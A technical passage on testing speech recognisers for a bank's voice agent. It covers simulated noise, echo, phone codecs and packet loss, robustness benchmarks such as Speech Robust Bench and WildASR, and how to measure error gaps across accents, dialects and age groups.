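### Choosing the noise

Two noises at the same SNR can affect recognition differently. White noise covers every frequency all the time, while traffic and chatter rise and fall, leaving moments when the speech is easier to hear. Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, compared white noise with recorded office, café and traffic noise, using English, Italian and German speech. They also calculated how much of the speech remained locally audible under each noise, which helps testers tell whether a recogniser failed on audible speech or the noise had left almost nothing to recognise.

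Larger models were generally more robust in Katkov and colleagues' tests, though changes to timing and pitch still caused errors. The models were more stable in Italian and German than in English, which the researchers tentatively attributed to the more regular spelling of Italian and German. The test speech came from Common Voice, which complicates the results because its volunteers often record with background noise.

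Background chatter can cause more recognition errors than its quiet gaps would suggest, because it contains competing words. *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018) found that chatter caused more errors than the other background sounds tested with a recogniser of that period.

A noise test can also be too easy if the developers trained the model on the same noise. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained small models to recognise single spoken words, then tested them at 5 dB.

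| Lowest error rate of any model | Training noises | New noises of the same kinds | Noises from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean speech | 13.2% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on noisy speech | 4.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% |

Baranger and Maison conclude that testers should never reuse the training noises. The last column is the best evidence for this. Noises from the other collection were the easiest for models trained on clean speech but the hardest for those trained on noise, so familiarity with the training noises must have helped. The middle column is weaker evidence, since those noises were also harder for the models trained on clean speech. A bank usually can't find out what a vendor trained on, so recording some noise of its own is a sensible precaution.

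### Rooms and distance

In a room, a microphone picks up the caller's voice directly, followed by many weaker copies that have bounced off the walls, floor and ceiling. A room impulse response describes this pattern. It is the sound that the microphone would pick up after one very short click. A program treats each sample of the speech as a small click and adds up all the resulting echoes, an operation called convolution:

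y[t] = h[0] × x[t] + h[1] × x[t−1] + h[2] × x[t−2] + …

Here x is the clean speech, h is the impulse response and y is the speech as it would sound in the room. In "fifteen", the echo of the first syllable spreads over the second, which distinguishes the word from "fifty".

The usual measure of echo is RT60, the time that the sound energy takes to fall by 60 dB, or to a millionth of its starting value. Sabine's formula estimates it from the size of the room and how much sound its surfaces absorb:

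RT60 ≈ 0.161 × volume / (surface area × absorption coefficient)

A room of 5 by 4 by 3 metres has a volume of 60 cubic metres and a surface area of 94 square metres. If the surfaces absorb 20% of the sound that reaches them, RT60 is about 0.5 seconds. With harder surfaces that absorb 10%, it is about 1 second. Shah and colleagues use this formula to grade their simulated rooms, and also use impulse responses measured in real rooms.

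How echoey speech sounds depends on the microphone's distance from the mouth as well as on RT60, because a close microphone picks up mostly direct sound in any room. Goswami (2026), in *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, therefore also labels rooms by the ratio of direct to reflected sound and balances the test set across levels of echo. Goswami gives each impulse response the same energy before convolution, which keeps differences in loudness between rooms small.

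Tay and colleagues simulate distance by keeping RT60 fixed and moving the speaker to 4, 8 and 16 metres from the microphone. Each doubling of distance weakens the direct sound by about 6 dB, while the reflected sound stays at roughly the same level. These distances suit a meeting room or lecture hall better than a phone call.

### Phone lines, clipping and lost audio

A traditional phone line carries 8,000 samples a second, so it can't carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where much of the energy in "s" and "f" lies. To simulate such a line, Tay and colleagues reduce the audio to that rate, pass it through a codec (a program that compresses and restores sound), and convert it back to the 16,000 samples a second that they give every recogniser. The last step does not restore the lost frequencies. Their two codecs are G.711, the landline standard, and GSM, from older mobile phones.

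Internet calls often use a different codec, Opus, which *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio* (2025) describes as part of Microsoft Teams and Google Meet. A bank whose customers call through an app should test with the codec the app uses.

Clipping happens when a sound is too loud for the recording equipment, which flattens the peaks of the wave. Tay and colleagues flatten the highest 40% of sample values in each utterance, then restore the original loudness. They test only this one severe level, so their results can't show how much clipping makes a recogniser start to fail.

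Internet calls also lose packets, which are short pieces of audio, often 20 milliseconds long. The simplest simulation drops each packet independently. Real losses tend to come in bursts, which the Gilbert–Elliott model imitates by switching between a good and a bad state. If every packet in the bad state is lost, and p and r are the chances of entering and leaving that state at each packet:

average loss = p / (p + r)

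average burst length = 1 / r packets

With r = 0.2 and p = 0.022, the line loses 10% of packets in bursts that average five packets, or a tenth of a second. A burst that long could remove most of a short syllable. Independent losses at the same 10% rate would mostly remove single packets, which software can often conceal. The average loss rate alone therefore doesn't fully describe the test.

*Large Speech Model Enabled Semantic Communication* (2025) tests both patterns at average losses of up to 30%. *Error-Resilient Semantic Communication for Speech Transmission over Packet-Loss Networks* (2025) varies the burst length while holding the average loss at 10%, and also replays real loss patterns from a public dataset. Both papers evaluate speech transmission, but the same simulations can be used to test a recogniser. The tester should also run the codec's own repair methods, because replacing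 lost packets with silence usually exaggerates the damage.

Tay and colleagues also insert noise gaps, short bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech. The noise doesn't cover any words, so a recogniser only has to ignore it. A listener could still easily understand "transfer fifteen pounds to Anna" with a hiss before "to".

A severity ladder applies one distortion at several increasing strengths. These are some of the ladders in use:

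| Distortion | Test | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Shah and colleagues (appendix) | SNR of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB |
| Room echo, RT60 | Shah and colleagues | 0.27, 0.58, 0.99 and 1.33 seconds |
| Room echo, RT60 | Tay and colleagues | 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds |
| Distance | Tay and colleagues | 4, 8 and 16 metres |
| Noise gaps | Tay and colleagues | 3 or 5 gaps of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds |
| Packet loss | *Large Speech Model Enabled Semantic Communication* | averages from 0 to 30% |

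A noise ladder is most useful when the tester knows which step matches real use. Chondhekar and colleagues treat 10 dB as severe noise, typical of a busy clinic. But *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024) puts CHiME-3's real recordings, made in cafés, on buses and in streets, at about 2 to 7 dB. Results from the upper half of Shah and colleagues' noise ladder would be of little use for predicting how well a system handles callers in such places.

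### Speech Robust Bench

Speech Robust Bench, which Shah and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025, combines many such distortions in one test. Its 114 perturbations cover background noise, room acoustics, audio processing such as filtering, special effects such as changes of pitch and speed, and deliberate attacks on the recogniser. The benchmark also includes synthetic speech and real recordings of accents, meetings and dinner parties. The published results cover recognisers from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

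Averaging raw WER degradation over all these conditions would let the most severe ones dominate. Shah and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of how much each distortion damages the sound:

normalised degradation = WER degradation / estimated loss of speech quality

The estimate comes from two programs, PESQ and DNSMOS, that predict how people would rate a recording. Shah and colleagues rescale the scores to an average of 50. The mildest treble boost scores 11.6, and white noise at 0 dB scores 100.9, so ten extra points of WER count almost nine times as much under the treble boost as under the white noise. This weighting is useful because it draws attention to recognisers that fail on audio that would hardly bother a listener.

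A normalised score is harder to interpret, however, because a bank can't convert a score of 13 into the number of errors its callers will experience. The method also gives the least weight to errors in the worst conditions, which may be the ones the bank's callers face. It relies on programs whose scores can differ widely. For synthetic speech, DNSMOS gives a damage score of 15.7 and PESQ gives 83.4 on the same scale. PESQ compares a recording with the original, so it gives a clear voice a worse score for differing from the original voice. The two programs' scores for slowed-down speech differ in a similar way.

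Sound quality is also an imperfect guide to how hard speech is to recognise. In *A Semi-spontaneous Dutch Speech Dataset for Speech Enhancement and Speech Recognition*, de Groot, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 80 people in four busy public buildings. DNSMOS sound-quality scores were significantly lower in an exhibition hall than in the other three buildings, but the eight recognisers did not do significantly worse there. Google's Chirp 3 had its lowest WER, 9.8%, in that hall.

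The overall score on Speech Robust Bench is the plain average of nine categories, and lower is better. Whisper large-v2 was the most robust English model, at 13.0. Nvidia's Canary, which then led the Open ASR Leaderboard, came fifth at 17.5. Much of the gap came from special effects (2.8 for Whisper against 15.0 for Canary) and room acoustics (4.5 against 15.3). The two were close on environmental noise (3.1 against 4.4), so the overall ranking would have misled someone choosing between them for a noisy room without much echo.

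Nearly three-quarters of Whisper's overall score comes from three categories: accents, meetings and dinner parties recorded by near microphones, and meetings and dinner parties recorded by distant microphones. The baseline for all three is audiobook readings by other people, so the score comes mostly from unmatched comparisons, even though most of the benchmark's perturbations are matched.

### WildASR

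Tay and colleagues released the WildASR benchmark with *Back to Basics* in March 2026. It covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and they tested seven systems on it, including Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro. For the environmental part, they apply distortions to recordings of human speakers, both read sentences and spontaneous conversations. Separate parts cover groups of speakers and difficult forms of speech.

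The table gives the average error rate of the seven systems over all severity levels. English figures count words, and the others count characters.

| Condition | English, read | English, conversation | Chinese, conversation | Japanese, conversation | Korean, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.1% | 19.9% | 14.6% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| Room echo | 9.5% | 31.9% | 25.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% |
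| Distance | 15.8% | 26.0% | 23.1% | 33.7% | 40.1% |
| Landline (G.711) | 10.4% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 29.1% | 24.8% |
| Mobile (GSM) | 5.2% | 22.9% | 25.0% | 33.8% | 47.6% |
| Noise gaps | 6.7% | 87.6% | 24.9% | 138.7% | 140.5% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% | 37.3% | 52.0% | 46.6% |

Noise gaps have by far the most uneven effect. They raised the average English error from 4.1% to 6.7% on read sentences but from 19.9% to 87.6% on conversation. Error rates exceeded 100% in Japanese and Korean, so the systems must have been writing a lot of text that nobody spoke. The problem was not confined to the weakest systems, since Gemini 3 Pro, which did well on clean read speech, averaged 61.2% error over the four languages. A single system that invents very long passages could still inflate the averages across systems.

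It is unclear why the effect was so much smaller in Chinese. Tay and colleagues suggest that conversation is harder in general because it varies more, but this doesn't explain why the rise was 10 points in Chinese and 121 in Korean. Other distortions also affected the languages differently. The GSM codec added 3 points to English conversation and 28 to Korean. Words and characters are different units, so these figures can't rank the languages precisely, but they show that a phone-line test in English is a poor substitute for one in Korean.

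The averages for English read speech need particular care. Tay and colleagues also report results for each of the seven systems, so readers can calculate the median.

| English, read | Average | Median | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.1% | 3.6% | Nova 2, 6.0% |
| Room echo | 9.5% | 5.1% | Nova 2, 31.0% |
| Distance | 15.8% | 6.5% | Nova 2, 71.0% |
| Landline (G.711) | 10.4% | 4.2% | Qwen2-Audio, 48.3% |
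| Mobile (GSM) | 5.2% | 4.3% | Qwen2-Audio, 8.8% |
| Noise gaps | 6.7% | 5.5% | Scribe V1, 11.3% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 8.5% | Nova 2, 60.4% |

Nearly all of the landline's 6.3-point effect on read English comes from Qwen2-Audio, which did very badly. The other six systems got worse by about 0.3 points on average, so a typical system handled the landline almost as well as clean speech. Qwen2-Audio did much better on English over GSM, and its result on Chinese over the same simulated landline was close to its result on clean speech (8.8%, against 9.1%).

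Averaging over severity levels can also hide a sudden failure. Tay and colleagues plotted Qwen2-Audio's errors on read speech as echo increased. The overall error rose gradually, but the 90th percentile, the error rate that the worst tenth of utterances exceed, rose faster. They call the point where this curve steepens the P90 elbow. Past that point, most callers may notice little difference while a minority get useless transcripts.

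### How well mixed noise predicts real noise

Katkov and colleagues mixed real café noise into recorded speech, but the speakers had not been talking over that noise, and the speech still lacked the café's acoustics.

Even a simulation with the right overall WER can produce the wrong kinds of error. *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (2019) used conversations with an Alexa program about films, and added enough noise to bring the WER close to that of the original recognition results. Deletions made up 58% of the simulated errors, whereas the most common real errors were substitutions (48%). Part of the reason is that some real errors come from accents and other causes, so matching the total with noise alone takes too much noise, which sometimes left the transcript empty. This matters for the bank because an agent will probably ask about an empty transcript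 but may act on a wrong amount.

Mixing noise into recordings also leaves out the Lombard effect, the louder and clearer voice that people use in noise. Part of its benefit comes from a better SNR. *Synthesizing the Lombard Effect* removed this part by adjusting the noise level to match each voice. In the loudest noise, clearer articulation combined with greater vocal effort still lowered WER the most, particularly in restaurant chatter. At the strongest setting, however, the synthesised speech became harder to recognise, probably because it was too unlike the recogniser's training data.

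Testers can capture this effect and still get a clean recording. For *Deep Speech* (2014), an early neural recogniser, researchers played loud noise to people through headphones as they recorded sentences, so the microphone picked up raised voices without the noise. They used the recordings for training, but the same method would work for a test. The tester would mix the headphone noise into the recording afterwards and keep the version without noise for comparison.

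The VOICES recordings were made by replaying existing speech through a loudspeaker in furnished rooms while other loudspeakers played background noise. They capture real room acoustics and can be compared with the original speech, but the speakers never heard the noise and so didn't adjust their voices to it.

Recordings made in real noise avoid all these problems, but they don't allow a clean comparison. In de Groot and colleagues' public buildings, average WER ranged from 11.2% for Chirp 3 to 62.5% for Whisper large-v3-turbo, a faster version of Whisper. The full Whisper large-v3 had 15.8%, although the two perform comparably on clean read Dutch. The faster version would have been a bad choice for those buildings, but its errors may come from the noise, the microphone's distance or the unscripted speech. A tester who needs both a realistic score and a diagnosis should use a small set of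 real recordings alongside the simulations. If the two rank the candidate systems differently, the real recordings deserve more weight.

### Processing on the device

Phones and laptops often apply noise suppression before the audio reaches the recogniser. Chondhekar and colleagues note that operating systems may do this by default, and that the software is designed to make speech pleasant for people. They tested one suppression method with four recognisers on the original consultations and nine noisy versions. It increased error rates in all 40 combinations, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. In hospital noise at 10 dB, suppression raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%, not counting differences such as "5mg" and "five milligrams".

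De Groot and colleagues found much the same in real noise, with five suppression methods and eight recognisers. All five methods raised the median estimated sound quality, but none significantly lowered any recogniser's WER, and most combinations of method and recogniser raised it. For Chirp 3, WER rose from 11.2% to between 11.9% and 16.5%, depending on the method. This is probably partly because suppression removes or distorts parts of the speech, while modern recognisers are already trained on noisy recordings. But *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026), a study of Bengali and English, cites earlier work in which suppression cut WER on CHiME-4 by over 30% relative to the unprocessed audio.

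Noisy audio sent straight to the recogniser skips the phone's processing, so the test can be easier than real use. To include that processing, the tester can play speech and noise through loudspeakers to the actual phone, with its normal settings, and score the audio that reaches the recogniser. A simulation should apply distortions in the order they occur in a call: room echo, background noise, clipping at the microphone, noise suppression, the codec and then packet loss. For example, adding café noise after the codec would give the recogniser high frequencies that a landline cannot carry.

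## Testing across accents, dialects and age groups

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own words and grammar. A bank can test how its recogniser handles a Scottish accent by having a customer read "Transfer fifteen pounds to Anna" from a card. That doesn't test dialect, because a customer speaking freely might say "Send Anna fifteen pounds the morn", where "the morn" is Scots for "tomorrow". A recogniser that handles Scottish vowels well could still transcribe "the morn" as "this morning", and the agent would get the date wrong.

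*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), the usual starting point for this research, tested five commercial recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Some of the Black speakers used African American Vernacular English, but the gap was equally large on phrases that people in both groups had said in identical words, so the main cause was probably pronunciation rather than grammar or vocabulary.

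The recognisers that Koenecke and colleagues tested are long out of date, but their study design is still a good model. They gave the Black and white groups the same proportions of each gender and age group, checked whether the two groups' sentences were equally predictable, and measured how much dialect grammar the speakers used. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that the groups could still differ in their combinations of gender and age, for example if the women were mostly young in one group and mostly old in the other. They also note that Black speakers from Rochester had about the same WER as white speakers, so race alone can't explain the gap.

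### Choosing and labelling the groups

Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, recorded 90 people reading financial questions for the British bank NatWest and asked them to describe their own accents. The speakers gave 76 different descriptions, which the researchers merged into four groups of roughly 20 to 26 people: Scottish, Southern English, Other British and Non-British. "Other British" includes Northern Irish, Welsh, Mancunian, Yorkshire and Midlands accents, with about four speakers of each. If a recogniser failed only on the Northern Irish speakers, the group's average would show about a fifth of the effect.

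For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected unscripted speech from YouTube, so they had to infer accents from channel descriptions, video titles, comments and uploader information. They kept a channel only when these clues agreed. This seems reasonable for a channel's host but less so for guests. It may also favour strong accents, because a comedian known for sounding Scottish is easier to find this way than someone with a slight accent.

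The choice of categories can change what a test appears to find. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) groups the same English accents in three ways: native, second-language or foreign; native or non-native; and standard American or not. A Scottish speaker counts as native in the first two schemes and non-standard in the third. If a recogniser struggled only with Scottish speech, the results would look like a bias against native speakers under the second scheme and against non-standard accents under the third. Testers should therefore choose the groups before scoring and publish the original labels so others can regroup the results.

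### What can pass for an accent effect

A difference in error rate between two groups often comes from another factor that differs between them. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 20% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers, and gender makes no difference. If 60% of the men in the test are Black but 20% of the women are, the average WER is 16% for men and 12% for women, so the test appears to show a bias against men.

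Other differences between speakers seem to explain the gender gap found with Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 paid speakers. In the first published results, the word error rate for men was about twice that for women. Herron and colleagues found a similar gap with three older recognisers, including Whisper-medium, but the average difference disappeared when they compared only groups of men and women with the same age range, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background.

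In the same data, several groups of non-native speakers appeared easier to recognise than native speakers. When Herron and colleagues separated the native speakers by ethnicity, they found that Black native speakers had the highest WER with every recogniser, which had raised the native average.

Herron and colleagues found a higher WER for speakers aged 31 to 45 than for the other age groups. Because voices change very little in middle age, they took this as a sign that the groups differed in some other way, and the effect disappeared once they matched the groups. A bank can run the same check on its own test. If 35-year-olds and 45-year-olds get clearly different error rates, the accent groups probably also differ in something other than accent.

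Recording quality is harder to deal with, because removing its effect can also remove part of the real problem. Herron and colleagues discarded recordings with an SNR below 10 dB, along with speakers whose WER was more than three standard deviations from the average. This makes sense for isolating the effect of a voice, but they also note that poorer speakers in Fair-speech were more likely to have noisy surroundings or old equipment, and a bank's poorer customers will call with the same kind of equipment. A bank will also have customers whose speech the recogniser gets almost entirely wrong. It should therefore calculate the results with and without these exclusions.

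Differences between test sets can be larger than any plausible accent effect. Whisper Large had a WER of 38.2% on the Nepali-accented recordings by Dahal and Dahal, against OpenAI's published 3.0% on LibriSpeech. Dahal and Dahal warn that this comparison doesn't isolate accent. They labelled 29 of their 57 sessions as clean and 24 as mildly noisy, so scoring the clean sessions separately would be a good first step, though the sentences, equipment and scoring rules would still differ. Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 7.9% on the Indian-accented speech in GigaSpeechBench, which suggests that accent doesn't fully explain the 38.2%.

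### Same script or free speech

If everyone reads the same sentences, vocabulary and topic can't cause a difference between groups, but the test leaves out dialect almost entirely. In spontaneous speech people use their own words, but the system will make different errors for a group that happens to talk about football than for one that talks about medicine.

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, an open recogniser from Alibaba, gave very different results on scripted and YouTube speech. On Haq and colleagues' scripted questions, its word error rate (WER) was 11.4% for Scottish speakers and 11.8% for Southern English speakers, averaged over clean and degraded audio. On the YouTube speech that Tu and colleagues collected, its WER for Scottish English was 24.3%, the highest of six accents. Dialect words and faster, looser speech may explain much of the increase, though the YouTube recordings also differed in microphones,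 noise and topics. A bank that had seen only the scripted result would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model worked as well for its Scottish callers as for its Southern English ones.

The 2021 Dutch study *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* suggests that speaking style can also change the gap between groups. WER was higher when people talked to a machine than when they read aloud, by about 13.7 points for native speakers and 5.5 points for non-native speakers. The gap between the two groups was therefore about eight points smaller in the less scripted speech.

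Fair-speech uses a helpful design between scripted and spontaneous speech. Participants gave a smart speaker commands in their own words, so they had similar purposes but chose their own wording. A bank could ask each volunteer to send £15 to Anna tomorrow without giving them a sentence to read. Its testers would then have to transcribe what people said. Haq and colleagues instead scored against the script, which would exaggerate the disadvantage of non-native readers if they stumble more often.

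Some Chinese dialects are also hard to score because they have no standard written form. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that two recognisers may write the same phrase in different but equally reasonable characters. For Min, the reference is a Mandarin translation, so a recogniser that writes down the Min words would get a worse score than one that translates them. The lowest character error rate for each dialect ranged from 6.1% for Yue, which includes Cantonese, to 43.2% for Gan. It is hard to know how much of that range comes from recognition errors and how much from differences in how the words are written.

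### Gap, ratio and log ratio

Three simple measures compare a group's error rate with that of a reference group:

gap = group WER − reference WER

ratio = group WER / reference WER

log ratio = ln(group WER / reference WER)

These can disagree about which system treats people more equally. The two systems below are invented.

| | Southern English WER | Scottish WER | Gap | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
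| System A | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| System B | 15% | 24% | 9 points | 1.6 | 0.47 |

System A has the smaller gap in error rates between groups, and System B has the smaller ratio. System A makes fewer than half as many errors for Scottish callers as System B does. The bank should look at each group's error rate first, because a system can reduce both the gap and the ratio just by getting worse for the reference group.

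The gap in word error rate (WER) between two groups is easier to interpret than the ratio, since a gap of six percentage points means six extra errors per hundred words. The ratio is better for comparing tests of different difficulty, but it becomes unstable at very low error rates. If one group's WER is 0.2%, two more errors per thousand words double that rate.

The log ratio is mainly useful for averages. If a recogniser makes twice as many errors for one accent as for the reference group, and half as many for another, the ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, which suggests an overall disadvantage. The log ratios, 0.69 and −0.69, average zero. The log ratio has the same problem as the ratio at low error rates, and neither can be calculated if the reference group has no errors.

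Readers should check whether a paper's "gap" is relative or absolute. The WER gap that Herron and colleagues describe is the difference between the highest and lowest group WERs, expressed as a percentage of the overall average. For System A, with equal numbers of speakers in each group, the group WERs are 4% and 10% and the average is 7%. The six-point difference is therefore a WER gap of 86%.

The number of speakers limits how small a gap a test can detect. Herron and colleagues recommend calculating an average for each speaker first, so that a talkative person doesn't count more than a quiet one. They give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

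n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers, and δ is the gap to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If σ is 15 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 140.

Few accent tests are that large. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) includes 859 speakers and 108 accents, an average of about eight speakers per accent. The full sample is large enough to draw conclusions about African-accented English as a whole, but most individual accents have too few speakers to draw conclusions about them separately.

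### British accents at a bank

Haq and colleagues tested eleven versions of several recognisers on the four British and non-British groups, with clean audio and five kinds of simulated degradation. The averages over systems and accents were:

| Condition | Average WER |
|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0% |
| Room echo | 9.8% |
| Background noise | 11.8% |
| Telephone line | 12.9% |
| Competing speech | 20.0% |
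| Device and codec effects combined, with quieter voices | 28.6% |

Accent mattered much less than these conditions. For ten of the eleven versions, the difference between the best and worst accent group was 1.5 to 3.3 points, averaged over all conditions. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. If individual speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of only 5 points, four groups of 23 people will differ by about 2 points from best to worst even when accent has no effect.

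Eight of the eleven versions had a lower WER for Scottish speakers than for Southern English ones, although Haq and colleagues had expected regional British accents to be a problem because most recognisers are trained mainly on American speech. "Other British" was the hardest group for eight versions, and they suggest that the variety of accents within it is harder to handle than any single accent.

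The large exception was Qwen3-ASR-1.7B when the software fed it audio in one-second chunks. Its WER was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for each of the other groups. The model did not have this problem when it was given whole recordings. It is unclear why the chunks mainly affected Scottish speakers. A live agent can't wait for the whole recording, so the bank has to test accents in the mode it will use.

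Haq and colleagues also trained two recognisers further on British financial queries. This narrowed the accent spread from 2.3 to 1.5 points for Nvidia's Nemotron and from 2.7 to 1.7 for Parakeet. Nemotron's overall accuracy also improved by about two points, while Parakeet's hardly changed. With so few speakers, Nemotron's overall gain is probably better evidence that the extra training helped than the narrower spread is.

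### Accented English from YouTube and Africa

Tu and colleagues' test has ten hours of speech for each of six English accents. These are the results for four of the fifteen systems, along with the lowest WER any system achieved.

| WER | Indian | Filipino | Singaporean | Chinese | Japanese | Scottish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 17.6% | 27.2% |
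| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 7.0% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 14.6% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.0% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 17.1% | 38.0% | 35.9% | 66.1% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Lowest of fifteen | 7.0% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 15.3% | 23.7% |

Scottish English was the hardest accent for twelve of the fifteen systems, which shows that these systems can misunderstand native speakers too. Indian English was usually the easiest, but it was the hardest for Azure. A company with many Indian callers therefore could not judge how well Azure would understand them from its average over the six accents.

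The table is better for comparing systems on one accent than for comparing accents. Each accent has different videos, and the Indian speakers may have had better microphones. Tu and colleagues excluded videos longer than an hour to stop a few speakers from dominating, but ten hours could still come from little more than ten videos. The set also has no American or Southern English speech collected in the same way, so it can't show how many errors come from accent.

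Ashungafac and colleagues compared African-accented speech with the usual English benchmarks. Their test combines several collections, including read speech on medical and general subjects, two-person conversations, and a set of African names, numbers and spoken commands.

| WER | LibriSpeech | African, read | African, conversation | African names, numbers and commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.0% | 26.5% | 13.5% | 43.2% |
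| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 1.7% | 30.2% | 11.2% | 41.9% |
| Microsoft Azure | – | 28.4% | 13.3% | 35.7% |
| Intron Sahara V2 | – | 11.8% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Intron Health, which built the benchmark, also developed Sahara V2 and trained it on African English. Sahara leads by a wide margin on names and commands, but Parakeet did slightly better on conversation. If accent were the main difficulty for the other systems, they should have struggled with conversation too, so much of Sahara's advantage probably comes from knowing African names and medical terms. That is still valuable to a Nigerian bank, whose callers mostly want to send money to people with Nigerian names, but the bank might get part of the same benefit by giving a general recogniser a list of its customers' payees.

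### Children and older adults

Studies generally agree that recognisers do worse on children, according to Herron and colleagues, but disagree about older adults. The choice of recordings could explain much of this disagreement. Two studies, one by Tay and colleagues and one by Tu and colleagues, tested two of the same recognisers on both children and older adults.

| Error rate | Whisper Large v3, Tay | Whisper Large v3, Tu | GPT-4o Transcribe, Tay | GPT-4o Transcribe, Tu |
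|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, English | 21.7% | 21.2% | 29.4% | 35.9% |
| Older adults, English | 0.2% | 16.7% | 1.1% | 36.9% |
| Children, Chinese | 52.0% | 26.0% | 39.9% | 33.6% |
| Older adults, Chinese | 34.0% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% |

The two studies' results were roughly similar for English-speaking children, but for older English speakers, Whisper's error rate was about eighty times as high in one study as in the other. Tay and colleagues used short clips of elderly speakers, whom they defined as people aged 50 and over. The seven systems they tested had an average error rate of 1.3% on these clips, compared with 4.1% on clean read English from a general benchmark. Age doesn't make people easier to understand, so the clips must have been easier in other ways. Tu and colleagues used unscripted videos, which are probably closer to a phone call but don't isolate the effect of age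 either.

The Chinese children in Tay and colleagues' test were three to five years old, so a high error rate on their speech doesn't predict how well a recogniser will work for teenagers. On regional Mandarin accents, Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 7.5%, while the other six systems ranged from 37.9% to 62.5%. Tay and colleagues think Qwen2-Audio was probably trained on a wider range of Chinese speech. On non-native accents in English, error rates ranged only from 2.2% to 6.8%.

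For recognisers that take written instructions, the wording can affect results more than the choice of system. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same request to transcribe speech. The standard deviation of the error rate across the versions was at most 0.6 points for English, but 13.7 points for Chinese accents and 46.1 points for Chinese children. A tester who tries only one prompt could easily conclude that a model cannot understand children when the prompt is at fault.

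### Synthetic voices as a substitute

A speech synthesiser can read the same sentence in a Scottish and a Southern English voice, with identical recording quality and no difference in age, which appears to solve the main problem of accent testing. Herron and colleagues suggest using synthetic speech to isolate a speaker's characteristics, and cite earlier work in which artificial non-native speech reproduced recognisers' error patterns well.

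In Tay and colleagues' comparison, Whisper's error rate was 21.7% on recordings of real children but only 3.7% on synthetic copies of the same sentences. The synthetic speech had a childlike pitch but lacked the hesitations and unstable pronunciation of the real recordings.

Synthesisers may imitate adult accents better than children's speech, but a tester shouldn't assume so. Recording a few dozen real speakers reading the same sentences would show whether the synthetic voices produce a similar gap in accuracy between groups. Even if they do, synthetic voices would be safer for finding words that cause trouble than for estimating how often callers will have trouble.

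### Human listeners as a baseline

A high error rate for one group could mean that the recogniser handles those speakers poorly, or that anyone would find the recordings difficult. Testers can separate these explanations by asking people to transcribe the same audio. For example, a recogniser might have an error rate of 5% on adults' speech and 20% on children's. If human listeners have an error rate of 5% on both, the extra errors come from the recogniser. If the listeners also have an error rate of 20% on the children's speech, better recordings may be the first thing to try.

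Each group needs its own human baseline. Listeners' 4.7% average on Tay and colleagues' benchmark combines very different kinds of speech, so it can't serve as the baseline for children alone.

In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) compared speech recognisers with native Dutch listeners on speech from Dutch children, older Dutch adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of Belgium. Google's recogniser for telephone speech was the most accurate system. Overall, the recognisers performed about as well as the listeners, and better in some cases, with slight differences by age, regional accent and utterance length. This is evidence against the common assumption that human accuracy is always the upper limit.

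The researchers call these results preliminary, and the test was small. For the Flemish part, Popa's *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech* used 40 recorded sentences, ten from each region, balanced by age and gender. Huisman and colleagues also ran the recognisers on the full collection the recordings came from, and found that the choice of test set affected the conclusions. With ten sentences per region, a couple of unusually clear speakers could change the conclusions.

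A comparison with human listeners also depends on who the listeners are. A recogniser that transcribes Flemish as well as people from the Netherlands do may still be much worse at it than a bank clerk in Antwerp. Huisman (2026), in *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, therefore examined whether familiarity with children's speech affects how well people transcribe it. A bank should compare its recogniser with the staff who would otherwise answer the calls.

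Both people and speech recognisers can use context to guess an unclear word. *Accented sentence and word recognition* limits this by including sentences that end in an unlikely word, such as "nose", alongside predictable ones, such as "The farmer milked the cows". It compares Whisper with 75 people on 300 English sentences from 20 speakers, half with US accents and half with Mexican Spanish accents. The unlikely endings are a better test of hearing, and they resemble payees' names, which are also hard to predict from the rest of a sentence.

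### Accurate transcripts, unequal judgements

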